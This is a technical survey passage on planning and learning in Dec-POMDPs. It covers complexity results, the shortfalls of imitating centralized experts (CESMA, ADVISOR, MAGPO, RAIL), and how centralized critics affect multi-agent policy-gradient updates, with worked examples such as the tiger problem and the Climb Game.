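Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in 2003 that even approximating the optimum of a Dec-MDP, in one sense of approximation, is NEXP-hard (reported in Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*). The hardness of finding the exact optimum does not by itself imply this, because a policy can fall short of the optimum by very little. In the simpler tiling construction, a policy that fails on a single pair of squares loses only $1/n^4$ on average, or about $10^{-12}$ on the board of 1,024 by 1,024.

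The result concerns finite horizons and absolute error, meaning that the policy's expected reward must be within a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, however large the individual rewards are. The tiling construction suggests why finding such a policy is hard. If the penalty for a failed check is larger than $\varepsilon n^4$ instead of 1, a single failing pair of squares lowers the expected reward by more than $\varepsilon$. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of 0 must then pass every check, so it solves the puzzle. Writing down the larger penalty takes only about $4\log_2 n$ extra bits.

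That argument doesn't cover relative error, which is measured as a percentage of the optimum. However, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) notes that approximation with a relative error is already hard for a single controller, which is a special case of a team.

Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given reward. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in 1999 for POMDPs, under several definitions of long-run reward. Bernstein and colleagues extended the result to two-agent Dec-MDPs by adding a second agent that sees the state but cannot affect anything. The undecidability therefore comes from the acting agent's uncertainty about the state and does not require dividing the observations among several active agents.

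Undecidability applies to the exact threshold. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the 459th step add up to less than 1% of the maximum possible total. A planner that accepts an error of that size can solve a 459-step problem instead, which is possible in principle but may take far too much computation.

### Restrictions that make planning easier

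Each restriction in the table removes part of what makes the general problem hard.

| Restriction | What it removes | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share all observations instantly and free of charge | Private histories | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, and the shared observations reveal the state | Private histories and hidden state | Polynomial time |
| Each agent has its own part of the state, which it sees and only it can affect | The need to infer anything from one's history | NP-complete |
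| The same, and the reward is a sum of one term per agent | All interaction between agents | Polynomial time |
| Agents are interchangeable | The need to track which agent follows which policy | Polynomial in the number of agents, if all other sizes are fixed |

If communication is free, the team can act as a single controller that sees every agent's observations. If messages carry a penalty, the general problem is as hard as before, because the penalty may be so high that the team never sends any. Goldman and Zilberstein find that adding communication doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they study. Planning can also remain hard when agents share information only at intervals. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm for agents that share information every $K$ steps, in which the planner's state space grows doubly exponentially with $K$.

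For the third restriction, Goldman and Zilberstein use the example of two robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each robot observes its own location but not the other's, and movements sometimes fail. The other robot's position depends only on that robot's policy and chance, so a robot's own past gives no information about it, and the robot can choose each move from its current location and the time. For 100 squares and 20 steps, that takes a table of at most 2,000 entries instead of one entry for every route the robot might have taken. The robots still have to choose their tables together, because meeting depends on both. The resulting problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed plan in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find the best one.

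Karabulut and Braun study the last restriction. If agents are interchangeable, a planner only needs to track how many of them follow each policy. With two actions and two observations, each agent has 8 possible policies over two steps. For twelve agents, there are about 69 billion ways to assign these policies but only 50,388 distinct sets of counts. The reduction is small for small teams, and the number of policies per agent still grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

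### Planning and learning with shared information

Many teams share some information, but only after a delay or in one direction. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, show that such teams can sometimes plan in quasi-polynomial time. For $n = 1{,}000$, a typical quasi-polynomial function, $n^{\log_2 n}$, is about $10^{30}$, while the exponential function $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

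Liu and Zhang use Nayyar and colleagues' coordinator, which plans from common information alone. In the sharing patterns they study, the coordinator's belief depends on the common information but not on the rules it issued earlier, so planning doesn't require considering every possible past strategy. The common information still grows at each step, and if the tiger agents shared all their actions and sounds, there would be $36^9$, or about $10^{14}$, possible joint histories by the tenth step. Liu and Zhang therefore keep only the most recent common information.

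Discarding old information is safe only if recent observations say enough about the state. Liu and Zhang express this as *γ-observability*, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant unrelated to the discount factor. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, the joint observations they predict must satisfy

$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^{\top} b - \mathbb{O}^{\top} b' \rVert_1 \geq \gamma\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1,$$

where $\mathbb{O}$ is the matrix of observation probabilities in each state. In other words, beliefs that differ must lead to noticeably different observations. When both tiger agents listen, the condition holds with $\gamma = 0.7$. When either opens a door, both hear random sounds wherever the tiger is, so the condition fails and the guarantee doesn't cover the standard game.

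Sharing and observability are both necessary. Liu and Zhang prove that if either is missing, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. With both, their learning algorithm, which doesn't know the model in advance, needs time and samples of order

$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\varepsilon}} \log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $O$ are the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, $\delta$ is the probability of failure, and $C$ is a constant. Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.1 multiplies $\gamma^{-4}$ by about 2,400, so the guarantee can be useless in practice when the sensors are poor. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of samples to a polynomial by giving the learner access to the state during training, in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement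 Learning with Privileged Information*.

These guarantees are for equilibria, which in a team may be only person-by-person optimal, as when both tiger agents open the right-hand door whatever they hear. To find the team's best policy, the coordinator has to maximise over all the agents' rules jointly at every step. Liu and Zhang prove that this maximisation is NP-hard even for two agents.

They identify three structures that make this maximisation tractable:

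- Only one agent at a time affects the state, and the reward is a sum of one term per agent.
- The agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything the previous one knows.
- The state, observations and rewards separate into one independent part per agent.

Four of the paper's five sharing patterns have one of the first two structures. In the remaining pattern, all agents share everything one step late, and the guarantee requires the third structure. The paper therefore guarantees an approximate equilibrium, but not an approximate team optimum, for agents that share with a one-step delay and also affect one another.

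Nested information also helps in practice. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) reports that each planning update takes exponentially less time than in versions of the same algorithm that don't exploit the hierarchy.

In the sequel *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) let agents decide what else to share, with a penalty for sharing. If one agent can influence another that, without this extra sharing, wouldn't know what the first knew, the problem is PSPACE-hard even with γ-observability. They therefore focus on *quasi-classical* teams, in which each agent knows the information of everyone who influences it, much as in the partially nested teams of control theory.

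Even for these teams, the problem becomes NP-hard if an agent's decision to share can depend on its private information, because the decision is then itself a signal. Liu and colleagues require the decision to depend only on common information, although the agent may still share private observations. They add two technical conditions and show that dropping either makes the problem hard again. Under all these conditions, they obtain quasi-polynomial time and sample bounds for several sharing patterns.

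### What the hardness results leave open

The theorem of Bernstein and colleagues rules out a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct for every Dec-POMDP. It also gives strong evidence against any efficient way to convert every Dec-POMDP into an equivalent POMDP. It does not show that a particular task is hard, or that a method without guarantees will perform badly. A common objection is that worst-case theorems tell practitioners little, since nobody needs to solve the tiling problems used in the proof. Tessera and colleagues similarly caution that a benchmark's practical difficulty need not match the worst case.

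A problem's size is also a poor guide to its difficulty. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) finds that simple reactive policies are enough in the box-pushing and Mars rover tasks, but that agents need memory to do well in the much smaller tiger problem.

Algorithms can run in polynomial time if they give up the guarantee of finding the best policy. The same paper's algorithm does so by limiting each agent to a few memory states. For 50 steps of the tiger problem, its policies earn −80.90 with one memory state per agent, 54.11 with two, 71.64 with three and 69.71 with four. An agent with four memory states could ignore one and do at least as well as with three, so the search with four missed a better policy.

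## Why copying a centralised expert can fail

Planning is easier for a single expert that sees every agent's observations than for a decentralised team, and ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can train the expert. A natural approach is therefore to train one and then teach each agent to copy its part. This works if each agent's own history determines the action the expert would give it. Otherwise, the copies can earn much less reward than the best decentralised policy. When they do, part of their shortfall from the expert comes from the training method, not from the limits of what the agents observe.

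### Training students from a central expert

The method of Lin and colleagues, called CESMA, adapts a single-agent imitation algorithm named DAgger (dataset aggregation). It has four steps:

1. **Train the expert.** The expert receives all agents' observations as one input and chooses the joint action. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train it.
2. **Let the students act.** Each student chooses its own action from its own observation, badly at first, and the environment responds to the students' actions.
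3. **Label what they saw.** For each joint observation $o$ that the students meet, the expert computes the joint action it would have chosen. The program stores both in a shared dataset.
4. **Fit each student separately.** Student $i$ learns to predict the expert's action for it, $a_i^*$, from its own observation $o_i$.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the students stop improving. The fitting step minimises

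$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(a_i^*, \pi_i(o_i)\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for predicting badly. For discrete actions it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log_2 \pi_i(a_i^* \mid o_i)$, which is small when the student gives the expert's action a high probability.

The students act for themselves in step 2 so that they train on the situations they reach themselves, including those that follow mistakes the expert never makes. A student trained only on the expert's own runs would not know how to recover from such mistakes. But this does not give any student more to observe, so the expert's label can still depend on something only a teammate saw.

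In experiments published in 2021, the students performed as well as their experts on two tasks. One was a StarCraft II battle in which eight units with limited sight fought eight units run by the game's "very hard" computer opponent. The students had high win rates and sometimes won every test battle. The other was a navigation task in which three or six agents had to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. The experts in that task had earned more reward than agents trained by the method of Lowe and colleagues.

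The navigation task was a mild test of missing information, since each agent saw the positions of all landmarks and other agents and lacked only the other agents' velocities. Lin and colleagues also stopped training the students once their reward matched the expert's, so the curves do not show what further training would have done. In a version of the task with continuous actions, a lower prediction loss went with a higher reward, although past a certain point large reductions in loss added little reward. When observations are insufficient, a lower loss can even go with a lower reward.

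### Students learn an average

A student trained with cross-entropy becomes the sampled copy from the matching and guessing games. It plays each action as often as the expert does across the situations the student cannot tell apart. Weihs and colleagues call this *policy averaging*. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives the corresponding result for teams. It builds on work by Warrington and colleagues (2021) and takes the name *asymmetric learning failure* from that work.

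Averaging an expert's discrete actions gives a random mixture of them. With continuous actions, a student that outputs one number and minimises squared error learns the mean, which can be an action the expert never takes. *AgentMixer* gives the example of an agent crossing ice with pits in the middle. An expert that sees the pits goes round them on one side or the other, but a student that cannot see them averages the two routes and walks down the middle.

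In the guessing game, where each agent must name the other's bit, suppose that each student names its own bit with probability $p$ and the opposite bit otherwise. Each student is right half the time, whatever $p$ is. The team wins if both students name their own bits when the bits are equal, or if both name the opposite when they differ, so its probability of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right).$$

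The team wins with probability 1/4 at $p = 1/2$, the averaged policy, and 1/2 at $p = 1$, the best a decentralised team can do. A loss that counts each student's wrong predictions is the same in both cases. Cross-entropy is a worse guide because it is 1 bit per student at $p = 1/2$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Training with it leads the students to $p = 1/2$, where the team wins least often.

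The losses do not reflect the difference because they score each student separately, while the reward depends on both students being right at the same time. If the two students used one shared coin toss to decide whether both name their own bits or both name the opposite, each would still name 0 and 1 equally often, but the team would win half the time.

Further training on reward may not improve the averaged policy, because that policy is person-by-person optimal. As long as one student's answer is a fair coin toss, the other cannot raise the probability of winning by changing its own rule.

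### Copying the experts in the tiger problem

In the two-step tiger problem, the pooled-observation expert opens a door only if both agents heard the same side, which happens with probability 0.745. In the training data, an agent that has heard "left" therefore opens the right-hand door 74.5% of the time and listens again 25.5% of the time.

Students that sample these frequencies open the right door too often when their partner has heard something different. The table compares them with students that always take the expert's most likely action and with the best decentralised team. All three listen at the first step, as the expert does.

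| Second-step rule | How often each agent matches the expert at the second step | Expected two-step total |
|---|---|---|
| Take the expert's likeliest action | 74.5% | −14.2 |
| Sample the expert's action frequencies | 62.0% | −11.7 |
| Listen again | 25.5% | −4.0 |

The more often the agents match the expert, the lower their expected reward. When the sounds differ, students that sample open different doors with probability $0.745^2 \approx 0.56$ and receive a reward of $-100$. This outcome alone lowers their expected total reward by about 14, which is more than the whole difference between sampling and listening again.

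The worse policy again has the lower cross-entropy. The sampling students have a loss of about 0.82 bits each at the second step. Students that listened 99% of the time, and otherwise opened the door opposite the sound they heard, would earn about −4.1 but have a loss of about 5 bits.

Copying the state-seeing expert is far worse. That expert always knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. To a student that has heard nothing, the expert seems to open each door half the time, and a pair of students that copy this will open both treasure doors a quarter of the time, both tiger doors a quarter of the time, and different doors otherwise. Their expected reward per step is

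$$\tfrac{1}{4}(20) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) = -57.5,$$

or −115 over two steps. Labelling the students' own experience does not help, because no label ever tells them to listen. If two untrained students happened to listen together, the expert's labels would teach them to use what they had heard, but not that they should listen in the first place.

### Experts that have no reason to search

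Weihs and colleagues show the same failure with a single student. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor that extends $N$ squares each way, and the goal is at one end, chosen at random. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only $i$ squares ahead, so it learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end.

A sensible student would pick a direction, walk until it saw that end, and turn back if the goal was not there. For $N = 10$ and $i = 1$, this takes 19 steps on average. The imitator takes an average of 81 steps to wander within sight of an end, and 91 to reach the goal. It could also walk in a straight line, but it wanders because its teacher never had to search for the goal.

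The remedy in this case is a less informed teacher. In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues trained students to imitate teachers and varied how far each could see. Students came close to the best possible policy when their teacher saw no further than they did. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further, although the largest differences in range did not always give the worst results.

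Another of their examples has several doors. One gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which is the same in every episode. The others are unlocked and give −2, except for one, chosen anew each episode, that gives 2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it, so it never enters the code. The student copies the teacher but can't tell which door gives 2. With four doors, it opens one of the three unlocked ones at random and gets −2/3 on average, when it could get 1 by learning the code. Training the student on reward afterwards is unlikely to help, because it would have to find the code by chance.

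An expert may not demonstrate a convention that a team needs when its agents have only local observations. *AgentMixer* describes two agents that must cross between two sides through either of two passages. Each passage has room for two small agents or one large one, and the agents' sizes change from one episode to the next. An expert that sees both sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage together. An agent that cannot see its partner's size copies this and sometimes gets stuck. The agents could avoid every collision by always using different passages, but the expert does not demonstrate this convention because it does not need it.

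The paper also proves that if decentralised students can reproduce an optimal expert exactly, repeated copying converges to an optimal decentralised policy under idealised assumptions about training. This condition is sufficient, but the paper notes that it greatly limits where plain copying applies.

### When the expert randomises jointly

The two agents in the narrow corridor had full information, yet copies of their randomised expert still collided. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, give a similar example in which three agents each name a number and succeed if the numbers add up to 10. All three know the target. Their central expert always succeeds because it chooses the numbers one after another. It picks 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, always 3 for the second, and whatever brings the total to 10 for the third.

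The first and third students each learn to name 3 or 4 with equal probability. Since they draw separately, there are four equally likely outcomes:

| First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The students succeed half the time. If the expert always chose 4, 3 and 3, they could copy it perfectly and never fail. If it chose that pattern 90% of the time and 3, 3 and 4 otherwise, they would succeed 82% of the time.

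Better sensors would not help these students, whereas the students in the tiger problem fail because neither has access to what the other heard. A poor result from copying does not by itself show which cause is responsible, and in a complicated task both may be.

### Mixing imitation with reward

One response is to keep the expert and let the students rely on it less. Weihs and colleagues propose a method called ADVISOR that decides, situation by situation, whether a student should imitate or learn from reward. Alongside the student they train an auxiliary policy that does nothing but imitate. If $d$ is the divergence between the teacher's action distribution and the auxiliary policy's, imitation gets the weight

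$$w = e^{-\alpha d},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant, and learning from reward gets the weight $1 - w$. In the guessing game, the auxiliary policy would give the teacher's action probability 1/2, so $d = \ln 2$. With $\alpha = 4$, imitation would have a weight of only 1/16.

In the task with the doors and the code, which was designed to make imitation fail, methods based on ADVISOR reached the full reward of 1. Pure imitation scored −0.59, pure reinforcement learning 0, and fixed or sequential combinations of the two −0.17. These are the expected scores of the best of ten random settings of each method. ADVISOR also led in a multi-agent navigation task with a reduced range of sight, with a reward of −405.6 against −416.7 for imitation and −456.0 for reinforcement learning, but its advantage over imitation was much smaller there.

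In *Improved Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Augmented by Mixing Demonstrations*, Lee and Lee (2019) gradually reduce how much the team imitates an expert. They record episodes played by an expert that sees the state or the agents' pooled observations, and mix them with the team's own episodes. At first, all the episodes used to update the policy come from the expert. The expert's expected share then shrinks by a constant factor each round. They estimate how good each state is from the team's own episodes only, because a state may be much better for the expert than for the team. They report that the demonstrations significantly improved the policies learned in the Mars rover, box-pushing and tiger problems.

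### Keeping the expert close to its students

Both approaches leave the expert as it is. Li, Xie and Lu change it during training so that it never moves far from what the students can do. Their method, MAGPO, trains a central *guider* together with decentralised *learners*. The guider chooses the agents' actions in sequence, each in the light of those already chosen, so that it can explore coordinated behaviour without listing every joint action. Each round has four steps:

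1. The guider acts, and the program records what happens.
2. The guider improves its policy by reinforcement learning.
3. The learners move towards the improved guider.
4. The guider returns to the learners' policy.

The last step is always possible because a guider can ignore the actions chosen earlier in the sequence and behave like a set of separate agents. It also ensures that the guider improves on a policy the learners already have, rather than building on coordination they failed to copy.

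In the idealised version, the second step turns the current policy $\pi_k$ into

$$\hat{\mu}_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta\, Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after joint action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The learners then minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\mu}_k) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] + \text{constant}.$$

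The right-hand side contains the reward that the learners would earn, so the loss, unlike a sum of separate prediction errors, depends on whether their actions fit together. The order of the two policies in the divergence also matters, because with the learners' policy first, the loss is infinite if they give any probability to a joint action that the guider never takes. For the expert in the sum-to-10 example, the best copies would then be the two fixed patterns, both of which always succeed.

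Li, Xie and Lu prove that the learners' expected reward never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state and that each step is solved exactly, so it covers joint randomisation but not missing observations. It also does not guarantee that the learners reach the best decentralised policy.

The practical version approximates these steps with neural networks. Its loss compares each learner's choice with the guider's choice for that agent, given the actions recorded for the agents before it. If the guider almost always followed the random pattern in the sum-to-10 example, this loss would again be smallest when the third learner named 3 and 4 equally often, so it is important to stop the guider from adopting such a pattern.

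A limit $\delta$, greater than 1, keeps the guider close to the learner. For each recorded action, the ratio of the guider's probability to the learner's should stay between $1/\delta$ and $\delta$. If a learner gives an action probability 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1.2, the guider should give it between about 0.42 and 0.6. Once the ratio reaches the limit, rewards no longer push the guider further away, and outside the limit an extra penalty pulls it back. The learners also receive some direct training on reward, which helps because the recorded behaviour is close to their own. The same addition did little for students of an unrestricted expert.

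The best $\delta$ depends on the task. A tight limit worked better in a game based on the sum-to-10 example, where the guider tended to learn coordination that separate agents could not reproduce. In a warehouse task where the guider was easier to copy, a tight limit slowed learning. A designer who does not know in advance how easy the guider will be to copy has to try several values.

### Results on 43 tasks

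Li, Xie and Lu tested MAGPO on 43 tasks in six environments, with ten training runs per task. They compared it with central controllers, which used the agents' pooled observations, and with decentralised baselines. One of the central controllers, Sable, also served as MAGPO's guider. The decentralised baselines were plain copying of a Sable expert and two reinforcement learning methods, MAPPO and HAPPO, which use central information only to evaluate actions during training. MAGPO scored higher than all the decentralised baselines on 32 tasks, and higher than every other method, including the central controllers, on 20. On 27 of the 32 tasks, its lead is visible in average scores rounded to two decimals.

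The table shows five of the tasks. In the first four, the agents choose numbers that must add up to a target, which changes at each of 100 steps. A correct total earns a reward of 2, or only 1 if an opponent guesses the first agent's number from that agent's past choices for the same target, so predictable play lowers the reward. In the fifth, four robots deliver shelves in a warehouse.

| Task | Sable (central) | Plain copying | MAGPO | MAPPO |
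|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, targets up to 30 | 153.7 | 112.0 | 153.1 | 156.4 |
| 3 agents, targets up to 50 | 125.0 | 76.3 | 156.6 | 158.1 |
| 5 agents, targets up to 80 | 48.4 | 19.6 | 157.6 | 142.5 |
| 8 agents, targets up to 100 | 28.9 | 24.0 | 129.9 | 127.3 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 43.6 | 14.4 | 31.0 | 26.3 |

All agents see the same target in the number games, so differences in what they observe cannot explain why copying does so badly. Part of the reason is that the central controller itself learned poorly with five or eight agents. The games are strong evidence against plain copying, but MAPPO, which has no expert to copy, did about as well as MAGPO in three of the four, so they are weaker evidence that a team needs a guider.

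The warehouse tasks give better evidence for the guider. MAGPO beat all three decentralised baselines on all 15 of them, although Sable scored higher on nine. The agents in these tasks see different things, so missing observations and joint randomisation could both have hurt plain copying, and the experiments do not separate the two.

MAGPO's performance also depends on how well its guider learns. When a different central controller replaced Sable as the guider, MAGPO did worse on a navigation task where that controller was weak and better on a warehouse task where it was strong.

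### Limiting what the expert can use

RAIL, the method of Mammadov and colleagues, has one expert and one student, and limits the expert's inputs instead of its distance from the student. The expert and the student each have an encoder that turns observations into a list of numbers. The encoders learn to produce nearly the same list for the same moment and different lists for different moments. Information that only the expert has cannot help the encoders agree, so they tend to leave it out. The expert learns a policy by reinforcement learning with these numbers as its only input. The student then uses the same policy with its own encoder, so it doesn't need a separate copying step.

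The reward must not influence the encoders. Otherwise, the teacher's encoder begins to include private information that increases the teacher's reward but that the student cannot reproduce.

In one test, an agent starts at the centre of a 9 by 9 grid and has to reach one of the four corners, which is chosen at random and shown only to the teacher. A conventional teacher goes straight there, and students trained by copying its recorded actions succeed 24% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed a corner. Students trained with the four-step procedure that Lin and colleagues adapted succeed 38% of the time. RAIL's teacher and student both succeed every time, but allowing the reward to change the encoders reduces the student's success rate to 28%.

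Two checks support the explanation. A separate network trained to predict the target corner from the teacher's encoded input was right 25.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance, but it predicted the agent's position perfectly. When Mammadov and colleagues removed the difference in information between teacher and student, all the ordinary imitation methods matched or came close to their teachers, so the students had failed because of missing information rather than poor learning ability.

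Reinforcement learning on the student's own observations also solved the corner task every time, so restricting the teacher did not improve final performance there. RAIL had a clearer advantage in a three-dimensional navigation task where the student had to act on images. It succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 78% for direct reinforcement learning.

RAIL requires paired teacher and student observations from the same moments, and it has no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce the teacher. Its experiments also leave out the main difficulty of controlling a team. An expert for several agents would need a separate restriction for each, so that agent $i$'s action depended only on what agent $i$ could observe. Such an expert would already be a decentralised policy. Training it could still be easier than training on raw images, but the designer would again have to find rules that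 work well together.

### Planning each agent's part separately

If a model of the environment is available, agents can plan how to carry out their parts of a central plan instead of copying it action by action. *Team-Imitate-Synchronize for Solving Dec-POMDPs* (Abdoo, Brafman and colleagues, 2022) first solves the team's problem as if all observations were shared. It then gives each agent a single-agent planning problem that rewards the agent for behaving as it does in the team plan, and then adjusts the agents' timing.

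*A Factored Approach To Solving Dec-POMDPs*, by Abdoo, Brafman and Shani, describes in detail a method with the same three stages. In its example, one agent pushes a light box into the next cell, checks that the push worked, and then joins its partner to push a heavy box the other way. The program takes simulated runs of the team plan and extracts the actions that affect things relevant to both agents, such as pushes, along with the circumstances in which they occurred.

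Each agent's own planning problem rewards it for taking its team-plan actions in the right circumstances and penalises it for taking them in others. The agent has its own sensors and may assume actions by its partner, but it does not receive its partner's observations. It therefore has a reason to check whether a box is in place before pushing, even if its partner did the checking in the team plan. A student trained only to match actions would have no such reason.

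The resulting plans may not be synchronised. The program adds waiting actions to make it more likely that steps happen in the intended order and that agents make joint pushes at the same time. Where agents might otherwise alternate forever, with one pushing while the other checks, the program also makes each of the $n$ agents repeat the joint push $n$ times.

On a small box-pushing problem with 8 states, this method scored about 414, compared with 455 for the exact planner from *Incremental Clustering and Expansion*. On the largest box-pushing problem, with 59,049 states, it took about an hour and a half in total, and the agents reached the goal in every simulated run. The exact planner could not solve that problem for any horizon. With less planning time per agent, the agents still reached the goal in 95% of runs, but the average value fell from 346 to 9.

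The method relies on a known model and on agents whose work mostly does not overlap. Each agent must also be able to gather enough information by itself. In the guessing game this is impossible, so separate planning could not recover the missing bit. The final adjustment is a heuristic and does not guarantee the best team policy.

In a later method of this kind, from *Solving Dec-POMDPs as POMDPs Using Imitation Learning* (2026), each agent imitates both the team's belief about the state and its own part of the team's behaviour. On standard Dec-POMDP benchmarks, the method outperformed both QMIX, a leading reinforcement learning method, and the best model-based planner.

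## Reinforcement learning with central information during training

A team can also learn its decentralised policies directly from reward, with no expert to copy. In the simplest version, *independent learning*, each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Each agent's rewards are hard to interpret because they depend on what its teammates have observed and how their behaviour changes as they learn.

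In the tiger problem, suppose agent 1 has heard "left" once and opens the right-hand door, while its partner opens the door opposite the sound it heard. The team receives +20, −100 or −50, depending on where the tiger is and what the partner heard. Agent 1's history is the same in all three cases, so its learning algorithm can only treat the differences as noise, and it needs many attempts to estimate the average, which is −12.2. If the partner meanwhile learns to open the right-hand door whatever it hears, the average changes to +9.5 and the old estimate no longer applies.

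Independent learners can also miss a good joint action when no information is hidden, as in the Climb Game, which has these rewards:

| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action | Agent 2: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: first action | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1: second action | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: third action | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's three actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and +3.7 on average, and agent 2's earn −6.3, −5.7 and +1.7. Both therefore learn to favour the third action. Agent 1 would do best with its first action only if agent 2 played its own first action more than about 65% of the time, assuming agent 2 split its remaining choices evenly between the other two. Bhustali and colleagues list such *shadowed equilibria* among the standard problems of multi-agent learning, along with teammates' changing behaviour and the difficulty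 of working out which agent earned a shared reward.

### Central critics

In actor-critic methods, such as that of Lowe and colleagues, the actor is an agent's policy, and the critic estimates the total reward that will follow an action. With a critic that receives all the agents' histories, agent $i$'s policy changes in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} V(\pi) \propto \mathbb{E}\left[Q(h, a)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right].$$

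Here $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters of agent $i$'s policy, and $Q(h, a)$ is the expected total reward if the team plays $a$ after joint history $h$ and then follows its current policies. Moving $\theta_i$ along the gradient of the logarithm makes $a_i$ more likely after $h_i$. The update therefore favours actions with high scores from the critic.

An independent learner replaces $Q(h, a)$ with its own estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this makes no difference to the average update if both critics are accurate, because

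$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\right].$$

The actor's part of the formula depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$, so the actor's average update is the same whether the critic averages over what the teammates saw and did or this averaging happens over many actor updates.

A central critic therefore does no more than a decentralised one to help the agents coordinate. In the Climb Game, it learns that the agents earn 11 when both play their first action, but agent 1's update for that action still averages the rewards across agent 2's actions, which are 11, −30 and 0. Over 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic ended up playing their third actions and earning 5, while a central controller always learned to earn 11. Agent 2 could have raised the reward to 6 by switching to its second action alone, but presumably didn't because the agents had almost stopped trying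 other actions. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already concluded that centralising the critic is not strictly beneficial.

It can also make individual updates noisier. Up to a constant factor, a joint-history critic adds

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\, \big\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \big\rVert^2\right]$$

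to the variance of a single update. This is never negative. Lyu and colleagues illustrate it with a version of the guessing game that pays 10 if both agents name the other's bit, −10 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. When both agents guess at random, an own-history critic scores every action 0. A joint-history critic gives 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, a variance of 50. All of that variation is useless to the actors, since neither can see the bit that would explain it. The theorem covers updates weighted by the raw value. Practical methods usually subtract a baseline first, which can remove some of the noise.

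### Critics that see only the state

Many methods give the critic the true state instead of the histories, because the state is usually much shorter and easier to learn from. This can change the average update and not just its variance. A state critic is safe if

$$Q(h, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\left[Q(s, a)\right],$$

but this equation can fail. Two joint histories may leave the same belief about the state and yet lead the agents to act differently later. Their true values then differ, while the average of the state values is the same for both.

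The tiger problem shows how large the error can be. In the version Lyu and colleagues use, opening a door ends the episode. Suppose both agents listen twice, and then each opens the door opposite the sound it heard more often, or a random door if it heard each sound once. Each listening step earns −2 and opening earns −12.175 on average, so listening at the start is worth $-2 - 2 - 12.175 = -16.175$. The state critic's input includes the tiger's location but not how many times the agents have listened. Two of the three steps in every episode are listening steps, so the critic's estimates are the same as if the agents listened again with probability 2/3 after each listening step. The agents would then listen three times on average instead of twice, which gives listening at the start a value of −18.175.

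Suppose both agents have heard "left" twice. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.999, and if the agents listen once more, they will still open the right-hand door afterwards. Opening it earns 19.93 on average, which Lyu and colleagues give as the value of listening here. Including the −2 for listening, the value is 17.93. The state critic still scores listening at −18.175, because it gives the same score whatever the agents have heard. This kind of critic therefore cannot account for the value of the information that listening provides.

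One remedy is to give the critic both the state and the joint history. Its average over states then equals $Q(h, a)$, so the expected update is correct again. However, the update has more variance, because the critic's score changes with a state that the actor cannot see.

| What the critic receives | Average update | Variance of the update, with an accurate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own history | Correct | Lowest |
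| All agents' histories | Correct | At least as high |
| All histories and the state | Correct | At least as high again |
| State alone | Can be wrong | Where the state values are unbiased, at least as high as with all histories |

The ranking assumes accurate critics, but the critics with the lowest variance in theory are often the hardest to learn. An own-history critic must average over everything the agent's teammates might have seen and done, and its target changes whenever their policies do. Choosing a critic therefore means trading off error in the critic against noise in the actor's updates.

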